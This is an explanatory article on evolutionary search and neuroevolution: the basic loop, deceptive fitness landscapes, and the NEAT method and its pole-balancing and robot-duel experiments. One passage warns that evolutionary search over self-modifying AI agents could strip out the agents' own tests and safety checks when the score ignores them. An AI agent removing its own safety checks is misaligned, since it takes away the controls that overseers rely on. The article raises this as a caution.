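# Open-ended evolutionary search over neural networks, code and self-modifying AI agents

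## What evolutionary search is and what it can search over

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that improve a design by making varied copies of it, testing them and building on some of the results. Engineers have used them for university timetables, crew schedules and problems in fluid mechanics. Researchers have also applied them to artificial neural networks since the late 1980s, and in 2025 and 2026 they applied them to AI agents that rewrite their own code.

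Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace evolutionary search to the 1950s and describe three groups that built working versions largely independently in the 1960s. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel developed evolutionary programming and John Holland developed the genetic algorithm. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented evolution strategies. Researchers began to treat these as variants of one technology only in the early 1990s. A fourth variant, genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, appeared at about the same time.

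### The loop

A run starts with a population, the set of candidates that the search program holds at one time. The program usually generates the first population at random. Each candidate has a genome, the description that the search program copies and varies, such as a string of bits, a list of numbers or the text of a program. The search program turns each genome into the thing it describes, tests it and records a score, called its fitness. In the selection step, it picks candidates to copy, mostly those with high fitness. It then introduces variation through mutation, which makes a small random change to one genome, and crossover, which builds a new genome from parts of two parents. The new candidates replace some or all of the old ones, and the cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

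In an example small enough to work by hand, the genome is three whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the score is 20 minus their total distance from 7, 2 and 5, respectively. The search program receives only the score, not the three target numbers. The population holds four genomes. After each round, the best two survive and two children replace the others, one made by crossover and one by mutation.

| Generation | Genome | Origin | Distance from 7 2 5 | Score |
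|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 3 2 9 | random | 4 + 0 + 4 | 12 |
| 1 | B: 8 6 4 | random | 1 + 4 + 1 | 14 |
| 1 | C: 1 9 5 | random | 6 + 7 + 0 | 7 |
| 1 | D: 5 7 1 | random | 2 + 5 + 4 | 9 |
| 2 | B: 8 6 4 | survivor | 1 + 4 + 1 | 14 |
| 2 | A: 3 2 9 | survivor | 4 + 0 + 4 | 12 |
| 2 | E: 8 2 9 | crossover: 8 from B, 2 9 from A | 1 + 0 + 4 | 15 |
| 2 | F: 8 7 4 | mutation of B | 1 + 5 + 1 | 13 |
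| 3 | E: 8 2 9 | survivor | 1 + 0 + 4 | 15 |
| 3 | B: 8 6 4 | survivor | 1 + 4 + 1 | 14 |
| 3 | G: 8 2 4 | crossover: 8 2 from E, 4 from B | 1 + 0 + 1 | 18 |
| 3 | H: 8 1 9 | mutation of E | 1 + 1 + 4 | 14 |

The best score rises from 14 to 15 to 18, and the population's average from 10.5 to 13.5 to 15.25. Both mutations made things worse, but they did no lasting harm because the parents stayed in the population. Losing genome C did more damage. Its last number, 5, was correct, but selection removed it in the first round because its other two numbers were bad. No surviving genome has a 5 in that place, so crossover cannot restore it and only a lucky mutation can. Eiben and Schoenauer call the general problem premature convergence, in which a population crowds into a narrow region and loses the benefit of having many candidates.

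Much of the skill in evolutionary search is in choosing how strongly to favor high-scoring candidates. The rule in the example, keeping a fixed top fraction, works quickly but soon reduces the population's variety. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and copies the best of them, so a middling candidate is sometimes copied. An older rule gives each candidate a chance of breeding proportional to its score, so a single outstanding candidate can quickly take over the population.

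Researchers also argued for years about crossover. Holland's followers considered it essential, but the early users of evolution strategies and evolutionary programming worked without it, and some later argued that it could do harm. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, the field came to agree that crossover is worth having where swapping parts between two parents makes sense for the problem, and that mutation alone can otherwise be enough. Swapping the middle number of a three-number genome clearly makes sense, but it is much less clear what it would mean to swap the middle of two neural networks with different structures.

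### Weights, topology and the use of a derivative

An artificial neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies any value passing along it. Each unit adds up the weighted values it receives, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the result onward. If a unit receives 1 and 3 through connections with weights 0.5 and −0.2, its total is −0.1. A network's topology is which units it has and which of them are connected. Two networks with the same topology can behave differently if their weights differ, and some topologies cannot perform a given task with any weights.

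Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to set a neural network's weights, its topology or both. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes a simple version that sets only the weights. The search generates 100 random sets of weights for one network and tests the network with each. It then keeps the best 20 sets, breeds 80 new ones from them by crossover and mutation, and tests again.

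Most neural networks get their weights by gradient descent. The programmer defines an error, and a procedure called backpropagation computes the derivative of that error with respect to each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. All the weights then move a little in the direction that lowers the error. This is very efficient because one pass through the network gives a direction for millions or billions of weights at once. But gradient descent requires an error that changes smoothly with the weights and an unbroken chain of calculation from the weights to the error, while evolutionary search requires only a final score for each candidate.

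That number can stand in for a derivative, at a price. Suppose a network has a single weight w, now at 1, and that its score is −(w − 3)². Trying 1.1 gives −3.61 and trying 0.9 gives −4.41. The difference of 0.8, divided by the gap of 0.2, is 4, which is exactly the derivative at that point. Modern evolution strategies do much the same with all the weights at once. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used, each step makes n noisy copies of the network and applies the update

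θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where θ is the list of weights, εᵢ the random noise for copy i, σ the size of the noise, Fᵢ the score of that copy and α the step size. Noise that led to high scores pulls the weights its way. Each step costs n complete trials, and for non-smooth problems in general, theory predicts that the number of steps will grow in proportion to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues replied that the difficulty of the task matters more than the raw count of weights, because a network can have many weights that add nothing to the problem. Later evidence favours them. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned language models with billions of weights using just 30 noisy copies per step.

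Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) that evolving a network's weights by mutation becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise as the mutations shrink. So evolution with tiny mutations has no special ability to find solutions that gradient descent would miss. Any difference has to come from larger mutations, crossover, keeping a varied population, or searching over something that has no derivative.

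When a good derivative is available, using it usually works better than evolutionary search. In *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the third chapter of the same textbook, Risi and co-authors trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits by several methods. Gradient descent reached 98.9% accuracy on unseen digits. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that keeps adjusting the size and direction of its mutations, reached 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm reached 82.4%. Each method was run only once, and Eiben and Schoenauer regard a single run of a randomised search as meaningless, so the order of the methods with the closest scores should be ignored. The gap of more than 16 points between the genetic algorithm and gradient descent is less likely to be due to chance.

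On a walking task in the same chapter, however, evolution did better than a standard reinforcement-learning method, which learns from rewards by estimating gradients. A simulated two-legged robot had to cross random terrain and average more than 300 points over 100 attempts. The reinforcement-learning method averaged about 240 to 250. When evolution scored each candidate on a single attempt, a poor walker could survive by drawing easy terrain, and the best result was about 220 to 230. Evolution passed 300 only after the fitness was changed to the average of 16 attempts, which removed most of that luck but made every evaluation take 16 times as much computation. That is a serious increase because Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that scoring takes up 99% of the computation in most practical uses of evolutionary search.

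Sometimes the goal itself is the reason there is no derivative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) concerns training a model so that its answer to a question matches its answer to a separate question about what it knows. The model processes the two questions as independent inputs, so ordinary backpropagation gives no gradient for the relation between them. An evolution strategy can instead use a score for how well the two answers fit together, which is easy to compute.

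### Local optima and deception

We can picture the possible genomes as a landscape in which height is fitness. A local optimum is a hilltop that is not the highest one. Every small step from it leads down, so a method that accepts only improvements stops there.

Lobo's *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* uses a landscape small enough to check completely. The genome is four bits, and the score depends only on how many of them are 1. Strings with zero, one, two and three ones score 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and 1111 scores the maximum, 4. From 0011, which scores 1, removing a one raises the score to 2 and adding a one lowers it to 0. A hill climber that always takes the best single-bit change ends at 0000 from 11 of the 16 possible starting points. It gets stuck there because every single-bit change lowers the score, and reaching 1111 would require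 changing all four bits.

Escape requires flipping all four bits at once. If each bit flips with a probability of one in four, this takes 256 tries on average, which is tolerable. With ten bits, each flipping with a probability of one in ten, it takes about ten billion. *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) defines the score for any length k as k if every bit is 1, and otherwise as k − 1 minus the number of ones.

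Crossover could combine 1100 and 0011 into 1111, but selection is likely to discard both first, because each scores 1 while 0000 scores 3. They are stepping stones, which are candidates that matter because of what can later come from them, whatever their own score.

This landscape is deceptive, meaning that following rising scores leads away from the solution. David Goldberg's original definition, from 1987, was that a problem is deceptive if the short pieces that look good separately do not form the best whole when crossover combines them. *Modeling epigenetic evolutionary algorithms* (2021) lists all the scores for a three-bit function of Goldberg's that fits this definition. The best string is 111, with 30 points, and 000 is second, with 28. But when each position is judged separately, 0 is always the better choice: strings with a 0 in the first position average 19 points and those with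 a 1 average 11, while the averages are 17 and 13 for the second position and 16 and 14 for the third.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use a looser definition: a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary method will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer gets free by pushing the fingers further in, but any score based on how nearly free they are would count that as a step backwards. Under this definition, the fault lies in the score instead of the search method, but a problem is then hard to call deceptive before someone has tried and failed to solve it. Lehman and Stanley report that some researchers thought the field had overemphasized deception, while Darrell Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging.

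A large population is a partial remedy, because candidates spread over several hills can keep exploring after one group gets stuck. The textbook's opening chapter presents this as a main advantage over methods that improve a single solution. However, its second chapter, *The Basics*, says that in practice most surviving candidates in a simple genetic algorithm tend to gather at a local optimum. The chapter also reports tests of several evolutionary methods on a standard 100-dimensional test function with many local optima. None found the highest point, although CMA-ES came close.

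### From weights to the searching program

Evolutionary search works on anything that a program can copy, vary and score. Researchers have applied it to more and more of the system, in roughly four stages.

Evolutionary search over neural networks began with the weights. A person designed the network's topology and evolution set its weights, which limited the result to what that topology allowed. Searching over topology loosened this limit. Early topology searches usually capped a network's complexity and began from random structures, whereas NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, starts from minimal networks and lets them grow.

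Programs are a wider search space than neural networks, because a program can express any procedure a computer can carry out, while a network's genome describes only one kind of machine. Genetic programming typically stores a program as a tree of expressions, so crossover can swap whole branches between two parents. However, even a small random edit to a program's text can stop it from running at all.

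The last target is the search program itself. In the examples above, a person chose how to mutate candidates, how many to keep and what to do with failures, and those choices stayed fixed throughout the run. Because these choices are also code, evolution can search over them too. The idea predates most work on evolving topologies. William Langdon's genetic programming bibliography includes Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis on learning how to learn. But it took a long time to find a way of generating code changes that were sensible often enough to make the idea practical.

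A language model is a large neural network, trained on text and code, that can write or edit programs on request. Its scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around it that turn it into an agent, for example by letting it open files, run tests and try again after an error. Because a scaffold is itself a program, an agent that can edit code can edit its own scaffold, as the self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 do.

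Letting evolutionary search change more of a system removes limits that people had set. Some of these limits ruled out better designs, while others stopped the search from exploiting flaws in the score. Eiben and Schoenauer observe that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that an evolutionary algorithm has. If a designer leaves something out of the score, selection does nothing to preserve it. The omission hardly matters when the genome is three numbers, because so little can change. But an agent's code may include its own tests and safety checks, which the search could remove if the score doesn't account for them.

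## NEAT: evolving the structure of a neural network, 1990s to 2002

In the late 1990s it was unclear whether evolving a neural network's topology was worth the effort. A large enough network can in principle approximate any continuous function, so an engineer could choose a generous number of hidden units (those between the inputs and the outputs) and let evolution set the weights. The main argument for evolving topology was that it would save the time people spent finding a workable number of hidden units by trial and error.

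Researchers studied the question using a small control problem called double pole balancing. A cart on a track 4.8 metres long carries two upright poles on hinges, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. Every 0.02 seconds, a neural network reads the state of the cart and poles and pushes the cart left or right. The attempt ends if a pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. In the harder version, the network receives the positions and angles but not the velocities, so a single reading does not show whether a pole is rising or falling. The network therefore needs recurrent connections, which feed earlier outputs back in and give it a short memory.

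Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, solved the harder version by evolving both weights and topology. In their method, Cellular Encoding, the genome is a program that specifies how a single cell divides into the units of a network. This encoding is indirect because the genome contains rules for building the network instead of a list of its connections. Rules can be reused, so a short genome can describe a large network.

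Three years later, in *Solving Non-Markovian Control Tasks with Neuro-Evolution*, Gomez and Miikkulainen solved the same task without evolving topology. Their method, Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), developed from an earlier one called SANE. SANE evolves a population of single units, assembles networks from them, and judges each unit by the scores of the networks it was part of. It also evolves a population of blueprints that specify which units to combine. ESP replaces the blueprints with a separate subpopulation of units for each hidden position in the network. Whenever the search got stuck, ESP restarted with a random number of hidden units, which was enough to make it five times faster than Cellular Encoding.

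Kenneth Stanley, then a doctoral student of Risto Miikkulainen's, wanted to evolve the topology of neural networks. In *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook, Miikkulainen recalls telling him around 1999 that it probably would not work. Together they developed NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), which they published in 2002 in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. They argued that evolving topology could be worthwhile if the method solved some problems that had held back earlier attempts.

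### Competing conventions

Crossover can produce a bad neural network from two good parents with the same topology. Suppose a network has three hidden units, A, B and C, each doing a different part of the job. The genome can list them in any of 3! = 6 orders without changing what the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its connections. If the order is [A, B, C] in one parent and [C, B, A] in the other, cutting both lists at the same point and swapping the ends produces [A, B, A] and [C, B, C]. Each child has two copies of one unit and lacks another. With ten hidden units there are 3,628,800 equivalent orders, so two good parents are unlikely to have the same one.

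Researchers call this the competing conventions problem, or the permutation problem. ESP largely avoids it because its units breed only with candidates for the same position. But networks with different topologies may not have corresponding positions. Their genomes can differ in length, and they can solve a task in similar ways with different arrangements of units.

*Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) recounts that some researchers dropped crossover and relied on mutation and selection, while others tried to repair it. GNARL, a 1993 system by Peter Angeline and colleagues, evolved topologies by mutation alone. Another system, PDGP, swapped whole pieces of network between parents, and its designers hoped that each piece did a self-contained job. Stanley and Miikkulainen objected that two different topologies may have no such pieces in common.

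The problem also persists in the design of larger networks. *Shortest Edit Path Crossover* (2022) includes an example in which standard crossover breaks up a part that both parents share, only because the parents list two of its units in a different order. The paper's remedy is to compare the two networks as graphs and work out which parts correspond. NEAT avoids this comparison by recording where each gene came from.

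### Genes that carry their history

A NEAT genome contains a list of node genes and a list of connection genes. The node genes list the network's inputs, hidden units and outputs. Each connection gene gives the units where the connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number that identifies its origin. A switched-off connection stays in the genome but has no effect on the network.

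Most mutations in NEAT change only weights. In most of the 2002 experiments, each genome had an 80% chance of weight mutation, in which case each weight had a 90% chance of a small change and a 10% chance of getting a new value. Structural changes were rarer, with a 5% chance of adding a connection with a random weight between two unconnected units and a 3% chance of adding a unit.

To add a unit, NEAT splits an existing connection. If input 2 connects to output 4 with a weight of 0.5, NEAT switches that connection off and creates unit 5 between them. The connection from 2 to 5 gets a weight of 1, and the one from 5 to 4 gets the old weight of 0.5. If unit 5 passed its input on unchanged, the network would behave exactly as before.

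The new unit applies an S-shaped function, φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4.9x)), so adding it still changes the network's behaviour. These starting weights only limit the change. For example, an input of 0.8 used to add 0.40 to the output unit's total and now adds 0.49, while an input of 0 used to add nothing and now adds 0.25.

The innovation numbers come from a single counter for the whole search. Whenever a mutation creates a connection, NEAT gives the connection the next number, and descendants that inherit it keep that number. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. However, NEAT checks only the current generation, so an identical connection that arises later gets a new number and counts as a different gene. The numbers therefore record ancestry, which is only indirect evidence that two genes have the same function.

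Stanley and Miikkulainen illustrate crossover with two parent networks. Both have inputs 1, 2 and 3, output 4 and hidden unit 5, and the second also has hidden unit 6.

| Innovation number | Connection | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→4 | on | on | matching |
| 2 | 2→4 | off | off | matching |
| 3 | 3→4 | on | on | matching |
| 4 | 2→5 | on | on | matching |
| 5 | 5→4 | on | off | matching |
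| 6 | 5→6 | absent | on | disjoint |
| 7 | 6→4 | absent | on | disjoint |
| 8 | 1→5 | on | absent | disjoint |
| 9 | 3→5 | absent | on | excess |
| 10 | 1→6 | absent | on | excess |

Both parents descend from a network in which a mutation split connection 2→4, creating genes 4 and 5. In parent 2's line, another mutation then split 5→4, creating genes 6 and 7. Genes with the same number match, and the child takes each of these from either parent at random. Genes without a match are disjoint if their numbers fall within the other parent's range and excess if they lie beyond it. The child takes all its unmatched genes from the fitter parent, so it has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10 if parent 2 is fitter, or 1 to 5 and 8 if parent 1 is. If the parents are equally fit, NEAT chooses the unmatched genes at random, so the child can have all ten.

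Under this rule, the child has exactly the same list of connections as its fitter parent, unless the parents tie in fitness. Crossover therefore mainly mixes weights, and new structure comes almost entirely from mutation.

### Species and shared fitness

Even a useful new unit or connection usually lowers a network's score until evolution has adjusted the weights around it. Smaller networks also improve faster than larger ones. If every network competed with every other, most additions would disappear within a generation or so. NEAT therefore divides the population into species, so that networks compete mainly with others of the same species.

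To decide whether two networks belong together, NEAT calculates a distance from their genes:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E is the number of excess genes, D the number of disjoint genes and W the average difference between the weights of matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts. In most of the experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1 and c₃ was 0.4.

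The two parents in the table have E = 2 and D = 3. Suppose W is 0.5. Stanley and Miikkulainen allow N to be 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 genes, so δ = 2 + 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.2. The threshold was 3.0, so these parents belong to different species and would rarely mate. If N were instead 9, the number of genes in the larger genome, δ would be only 0.76 and the parents would belong to the same species.

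In each generation, NEAT compares every network with one randomly chosen member of each species from the previous generation. It places the network in the first species whose chosen member is similar enough, or in a new species if there is no match.

NEAT then applies fitness sharing, which divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. Each species receives offspring in proportion to its total shared fitness. This total equals its members' average raw fitness, so a species does not receive more offspring just because it is larger.

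Suppose a population of 12 contains an old species of nine networks that each score 10, and a new species of three that score 4, 5 and 6. Each old network has a shared fitness of 10/9, for a total of 10. The new networks have shared fitnesses of 1.33, 1.67 and 2, for a total of 5. The old species therefore gets two-thirds of the 12 places, which is 8, and the new one gets 4, so it grows by one even though its members score half as much on average. If NEAT instead divided the places by total raw fitness, the new species would get 15/105 of them, or about 1.7. With the same average scores, it would get 0.9 places in the next generation and 0.5 in the one after that.

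The protection has limits. In the 2002 experiments, a species that went 15 generations without improving its best score could no longer reproduce. If the whole population stalled for more than 20 generations, only the top two species could reproduce.

### Starting with no hidden units

Every connection adds a weight that evolution has to set. Most earlier methods started from random topologies, which provided variety but also included many units and connections that had not been shown to be useful. A designer can lower the fitness scores of larger networks, but it is hard to know by how much, and the penalty changes what the search rewards.

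NEAT starts with minimal networks, whose inputs connect directly to their outputs with no hidden units. They grow only when a mutation adds structure that survives selection. This is meant to keep the networks small throughout the search, because a small final network would save little effort if evolution had to tune hundreds of weights to reach it. Starting this small depends on dividing the population into species, because the networks all begin with the same structure and ordinary selection would remove the early additions.

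### Testing growth on XOR

Stanley and Miikkulainen first checked that NEAT could grow a hidden unit when a task required one. They used the XOR function, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only when they differ. A network without hidden units cannot compute XOR. Its output unit's total is w₁a + w₂b + c, where a and b are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and c is a constant. The totals are w₁ + c and w₂ + c for the two cases that should give 1, and c and w₁ + w₂ + c for the two that should give 0. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the first two totals cannot both lie above a cut-off that the other two lie below.

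NEAT solved XOR in all 100 runs, testing 4,755 networks on average and 13,459 in the slowest run. The solutions were small, with 2.35 hidden units on average, but only 22 runs found the smallest possible network, which has one hidden unit.

### Balancing two poles

In the version with velocities, a network's fitness was the number of time steps it kept both poles up, and success meant 100,000 steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. NEAT needed an average of 3,600 evaluations (each a test of one network) and ESP needed 3,800, a difference that was not statistically significant. NEAT's solutions had zero to four hidden units, whereas the ESP networks had ten.

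Stanley and Miikkulainen followed one run generation by generation. For the first few generations, the population was a single species. In generation 21, a mutation in one of the older species linked the long pole's angle to a hidden unit that had previously received only the cart's position, and that species began to score much better. In generation 22, a younger species gained a link that let it combine the short pole's velocity with the long pole's angle. This younger species also connected the cart's position to the same unit in generation 28, and it solved the task in generation 29. It then made up only 38 of the 150 networks, and most of the species that had fallen behind were still alive.

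The version without velocities needed a different score. A network can keep the poles from falling by jerking the cart quickly back and forth, so that they wiggle in the air, without ever working out how fast they are moving. Counting time steps gives this trick full marks. Gruau and colleagues had therefore introduced a fitness function that penalises the wiggling, and ESP and NEAT both used it. It is F = 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₂, where

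f₁ = t/1000

f₂ = 0 if t < 100, and otherwise 0.75 / Σ(|x| + |ẋ| + |θ₁| + |θ̇₁|)

Here t is the number of steps, out of 1,000, for which the poles stay up. The sum adds the sizes of the cart's position and velocity and the long pole's angle and angular velocity over roughly the last 100 of those steps. For a network that lasts all 1,000 steps, F is about 0.17 if these four sizes total 0.1 at each step (a sum of about 10), and about 0.78 if they total 0.01 (a sum of about 1). A network that keeps the cart and long pole nearly still therefore scores more than four times as much as one that keeps them moving.

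Penalising wiggling made the task harder. In a later comparison, *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses* (Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen, 2008), ESP needed 7,374 evaluations when the score only counted time steps and 26,342 when it penalised wiggling.

The new score still measured balancing from only one starting position, so a solution also had to pass a separate test by keeping the poles up for 1,000 steps from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. *Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning Using Evolution Strategies* (Igel, 2003) applied CMA-ES to the task. Many early runs found networks that balanced the poles for 100,000 steps from the usual position but failed the test from the others, because CMA-ES shrank its mutations and stopped exploring once the score was close to its maximum. Igel fixed this by setting a minimum size for the mutations.

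Changing the test may be a simpler way to prevent wiggling. In *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi scored networks only on how long they kept the poles up, but tried each one from eight different starting states, and no wiggling solutions appeared.

Stanley and Miikkulainen compared their own results with figures that other researchers had published. The numbers are average evaluations per solution.

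| Method | What evolves | With velocities | Without velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | weights | 307,200 | not reported |
| Conventional neuroevolution | weights | 80,000 | not reported |
| SANE | units and blueprints | 12,600 | not reported |
| Cellular Encoding | weights and topology | not comparable | 840,000 |
| ESP | units for a fixed topology | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | weights and topology | 3,600 | 33,184 |

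When the networks were not given velocities, NEAT needed about one-fifth as many evaluations as ESP and one twenty-fifth as many as Cellular Encoding. The networks from all three methods did about equally well on the 625 starting positions. The comparison with Cellular Encoding is weak because its figure of 840,000 evaluations comes from a single run, as Gomez and colleagues point out.

Some of NEAT's solutions were compact. One had a single hidden unit with a connection back to itself, which let the network detect whether the two poles were falling towards or away from each other. It could then control the cart without calculating each pole's velocity separately.

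Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute the gap between NEAT and ESP to ESP's restarts. ESP had to restart an average of 4.06 times per solution, while NEAT never did. ESP therefore made 5.06 attempts per solution, and dividing its total of 169,466 evaluations by 5.06 gives about 33,500 per attempt, almost exactly NEAT's total. NEAT was no faster than a single ESP attempt, but it did not get stuck. Stanley and Miikkulainen credit its species, which search several topologies at once, so a dead end for one need not stop the others. New connections may also help a stuck network escape a local optimum by adding weights.

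### Removing parts of NEAT

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and repeating the easier task, the one with velocities. A run failed if it found no solution within 1,000 generations, and the averages exclude failed runs.

| Version | Average evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| No growth: ten hidden units from the start | 30,239 | 80% |
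| No species, random starting topologies | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting topologies | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |

Every reduced version did significantly worse than full NEAT. Removing crossover did the least harm, but still increased the number of evaluations by 54%. This is good evidence that crossover between different topologies can help, because the comparison used 120 runs of each version and changed nothing else. Angeline and colleagues had thought the prospects for such crossover were poor.

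The evidence for species is less clear. If all networks start without hidden units and there are no species, new structure dies out and the networks never grow. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore gave the version without species random starting topologies, which changed two things at once. The fair comparison is with the version that has both random starting topologies and species. The averages are close, at 25,600 without species and 23,033 with them, but five of 20 runs failed without species and one failed with them. Species probably made the search more reliable, but these numbers are too small to settle it. The case for species rests more on the argument that growth from a minimal start would fail without them.

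The version of NEAT without growth did worst, failing in 16 of 20 runs. It was a poor way to set the weights of a fixed network, though other methods did this well. ESP also used ten hidden units and needed only 3,800 evaluations, so the failures don't prove that a fixed layer of that size is a bad choice for the task.

### Later results on the same task

Within a year, a method with a fixed network topology again outperformed NEAT on pole balancing. Igel's CMA-ES method needed 895 evaluations when the network received velocities as input and 6,061 when it did not, while NEAT needed 3,600 and 33,184. In *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel later tested a CMA-ES method on five versions of pole balancing and found that it performed best overall among the methods they compared.

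Yet Igel did not conclude that topology was unimportant. CMA-ES needed 6,061 evaluations for networks with three hidden units, but for networks with 11 it needed 25,254 and failed in seven of 50 runs. Igel had also tried several kinds of recurrent network before choosing this one, and the 6,061 does not include those trials, whereas NEAT's total includes its search for a topology. CMA-ES is the better choice on this task if an engineer already knows a good small topology, but otherwise the gap between the methods is much smaller than the gap between the two totals.

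The totals also depend heavily on settings. For the version without velocities, NEAT used a population of 1,000 networks to match ESP. In 2004 Stanley reported 6,929 evaluations with a population of 16, a nearly fivefold improvement and about as large as NEAT's original lead over ESP. Gomez and colleagues report an improved total for ESP as well, 26,342, but their description of the task omits the test on 625 starting positions, so their criterion may have been easier. Their new method, CoSyNE, evolves each weight of a fixed topology in its own subpopulation and needed only 3,416 evaluations.

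NEAT did less well on harder versions of the task. Pagliuca and colleagues used eight starting states and, in some experiments, delayed the network's sensor readings by 0.02 seconds. After up to 16 million evaluations, three methods with fixed topologies had clearly beaten NEAT. The researchers had developed two of the three themselves and tuned those two more thoroughly than NEAT, for which they varied only the population size and the rate of adding units. Without the delay, however, NEAT reached 90% of the maximum score sooner than two of the three methods that eventually beat it.

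Pole balancing is also a narrow basis for general claims. One pole is so easy to balance that Gomez and colleagues solved the task by guessing weights at random, in 199 evaluations on average, while NEAT took 743. Balancing two poles is a real test, since guessing took 474,329 evaluations even when the network received velocities as inputs, but the solutions are still tiny networks with a handful of inputs and one output. The experiments show that NEAT can reliably find a suitable small topology for this task without being given one, but they do not show that evolving a topology is better than choosing it well, or that the method would work for much larger networks.

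NEAT is also likely to struggle with large networks because it adds connections slowly. In most of the experiments, each genome had a 5% chance of gaining one connection gene and a 3% chance of gaining two. If selection neither favours nor opposes growth, a line of descent gains about 0.11 genes per generation at these rates, so reaching 1,000 connections would take about 9,000 generations. Faster computers help, and *TensorNEAT* (2025) is a library for running NEAT on graphics processors, but a genome that lists every connection still has to acquire them a few at a time. For large networks, Stanley and others later turned to indirect encodings, in which one rule can produce many connections.

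## Growing complexity and indirect encodings, 2002 to 2009

In pole balancing, the search stops once a network keeps both poles up for long enough, because its score cannot rise any further. Stanley and Miikkulainen next wanted a problem with no known best solution, on which NEAT could keep improving. Researchers call such a search open-ended because it is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no fixed end point.

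Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, argued that a genome of fixed size suits competitive coevolution badly. It limits how complex a strategy can become, and once a good strategy takes up the whole genome, evolution can improve the strategy only by overwriting part of it. Suppose a robot dodges its opponent by moving left, and the opponent learns to block that side. A robot with a full genome can evolve to move right, but it loses the ability to move left and fails again when the opponent switches back. A robot whose network gains new units and connections can keep both moves. Stanley and Miikkulainen called this growth complexification.

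### Opponents as a moving target

In competitive coevolution, a candidate's fitness depends on how it does in contests against other evolving candidates. The designer only has to define who wins, not what good play is. As opponents improve, strategies that used to win start to lose, so there is always something left to improve. Ideally this leads to an arms race in which each side keeps outdoing the other.

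In practice, arms races are hard to start and easily stall, because evolution tends to find the simplest strategy that beats the current opponents. They can also cycle. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. A population facing C does well to evolve B, then A to beat B, then C to beat A. Each change wins more games, but after three the population is back where it started. The win rate doesn't reveal this, because it only measures performance against current opponents.

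One partial remedy is a hall of fame, a collection of past champions that current candidates must also play. A candidate loses points if it can no longer beat old strategies. But a hall of fame cannot help if the genome is too small to encode a better strategy, so Stanley and Miikkulainen combined it with genomes that can grow.

### The robot duel

Their test, which they had described in a December 2002 technical report, was a duel between two simulated robots. The robots start on opposite sides of a room, facing away from each other. They lose energy by moving and turning, and regain it by eating food scattered around the room. When the robots collide, the one with more energy wins. A robot therefore has to judge when to eat, when to chase and when to keep away. Each network receives readings from five food sensors, five opponent sensors, a wall sensor and a sensor for the difference in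 energy between the robots, plus a constant input. Its three outputs control turning and forward motion.

NEAT evolved two populations of 256 networks each. In every generation, each network played 12 opponents from the other population, once from each side of the room. Four of these opponents were the champions of the best species, and eight came at random from the hall of fame. A win earned one point, and a loss or a game with no winner after 750 time steps earned nothing.

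To measure progress, Stanley and Miikkulainen compared champions in matches of 288 games, playing 144 arrangements of food from both starting sides. They kept a list of dominant strategies, beginning with the champion of the first generation. A later champion joined the list only if it played a match against each strategy already there and won more games than it lost in every match. A network that beat the fourth strategy but lost to the third did not qualify, so the list could not contain a cycle. A dominant strategy could still lose to a champion that never made the list.

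Thirteen runs of 500 generations each produced about 15 dominant strategies on average. Over the runs, the average number of connections in the dominant networks tripled and the number of hidden units rose from zero to almost six. NEAT adds structure and never removes it, so Stanley and Miikkulainen did five more runs with winners chosen at random to check whether the networks would have grown anyway. Those populations contained both smaller and larger networks than the dominant ones, which they took as evidence that the growth was useful. This check is weak because a network picked at random from such a population would probably also be medium-sized.

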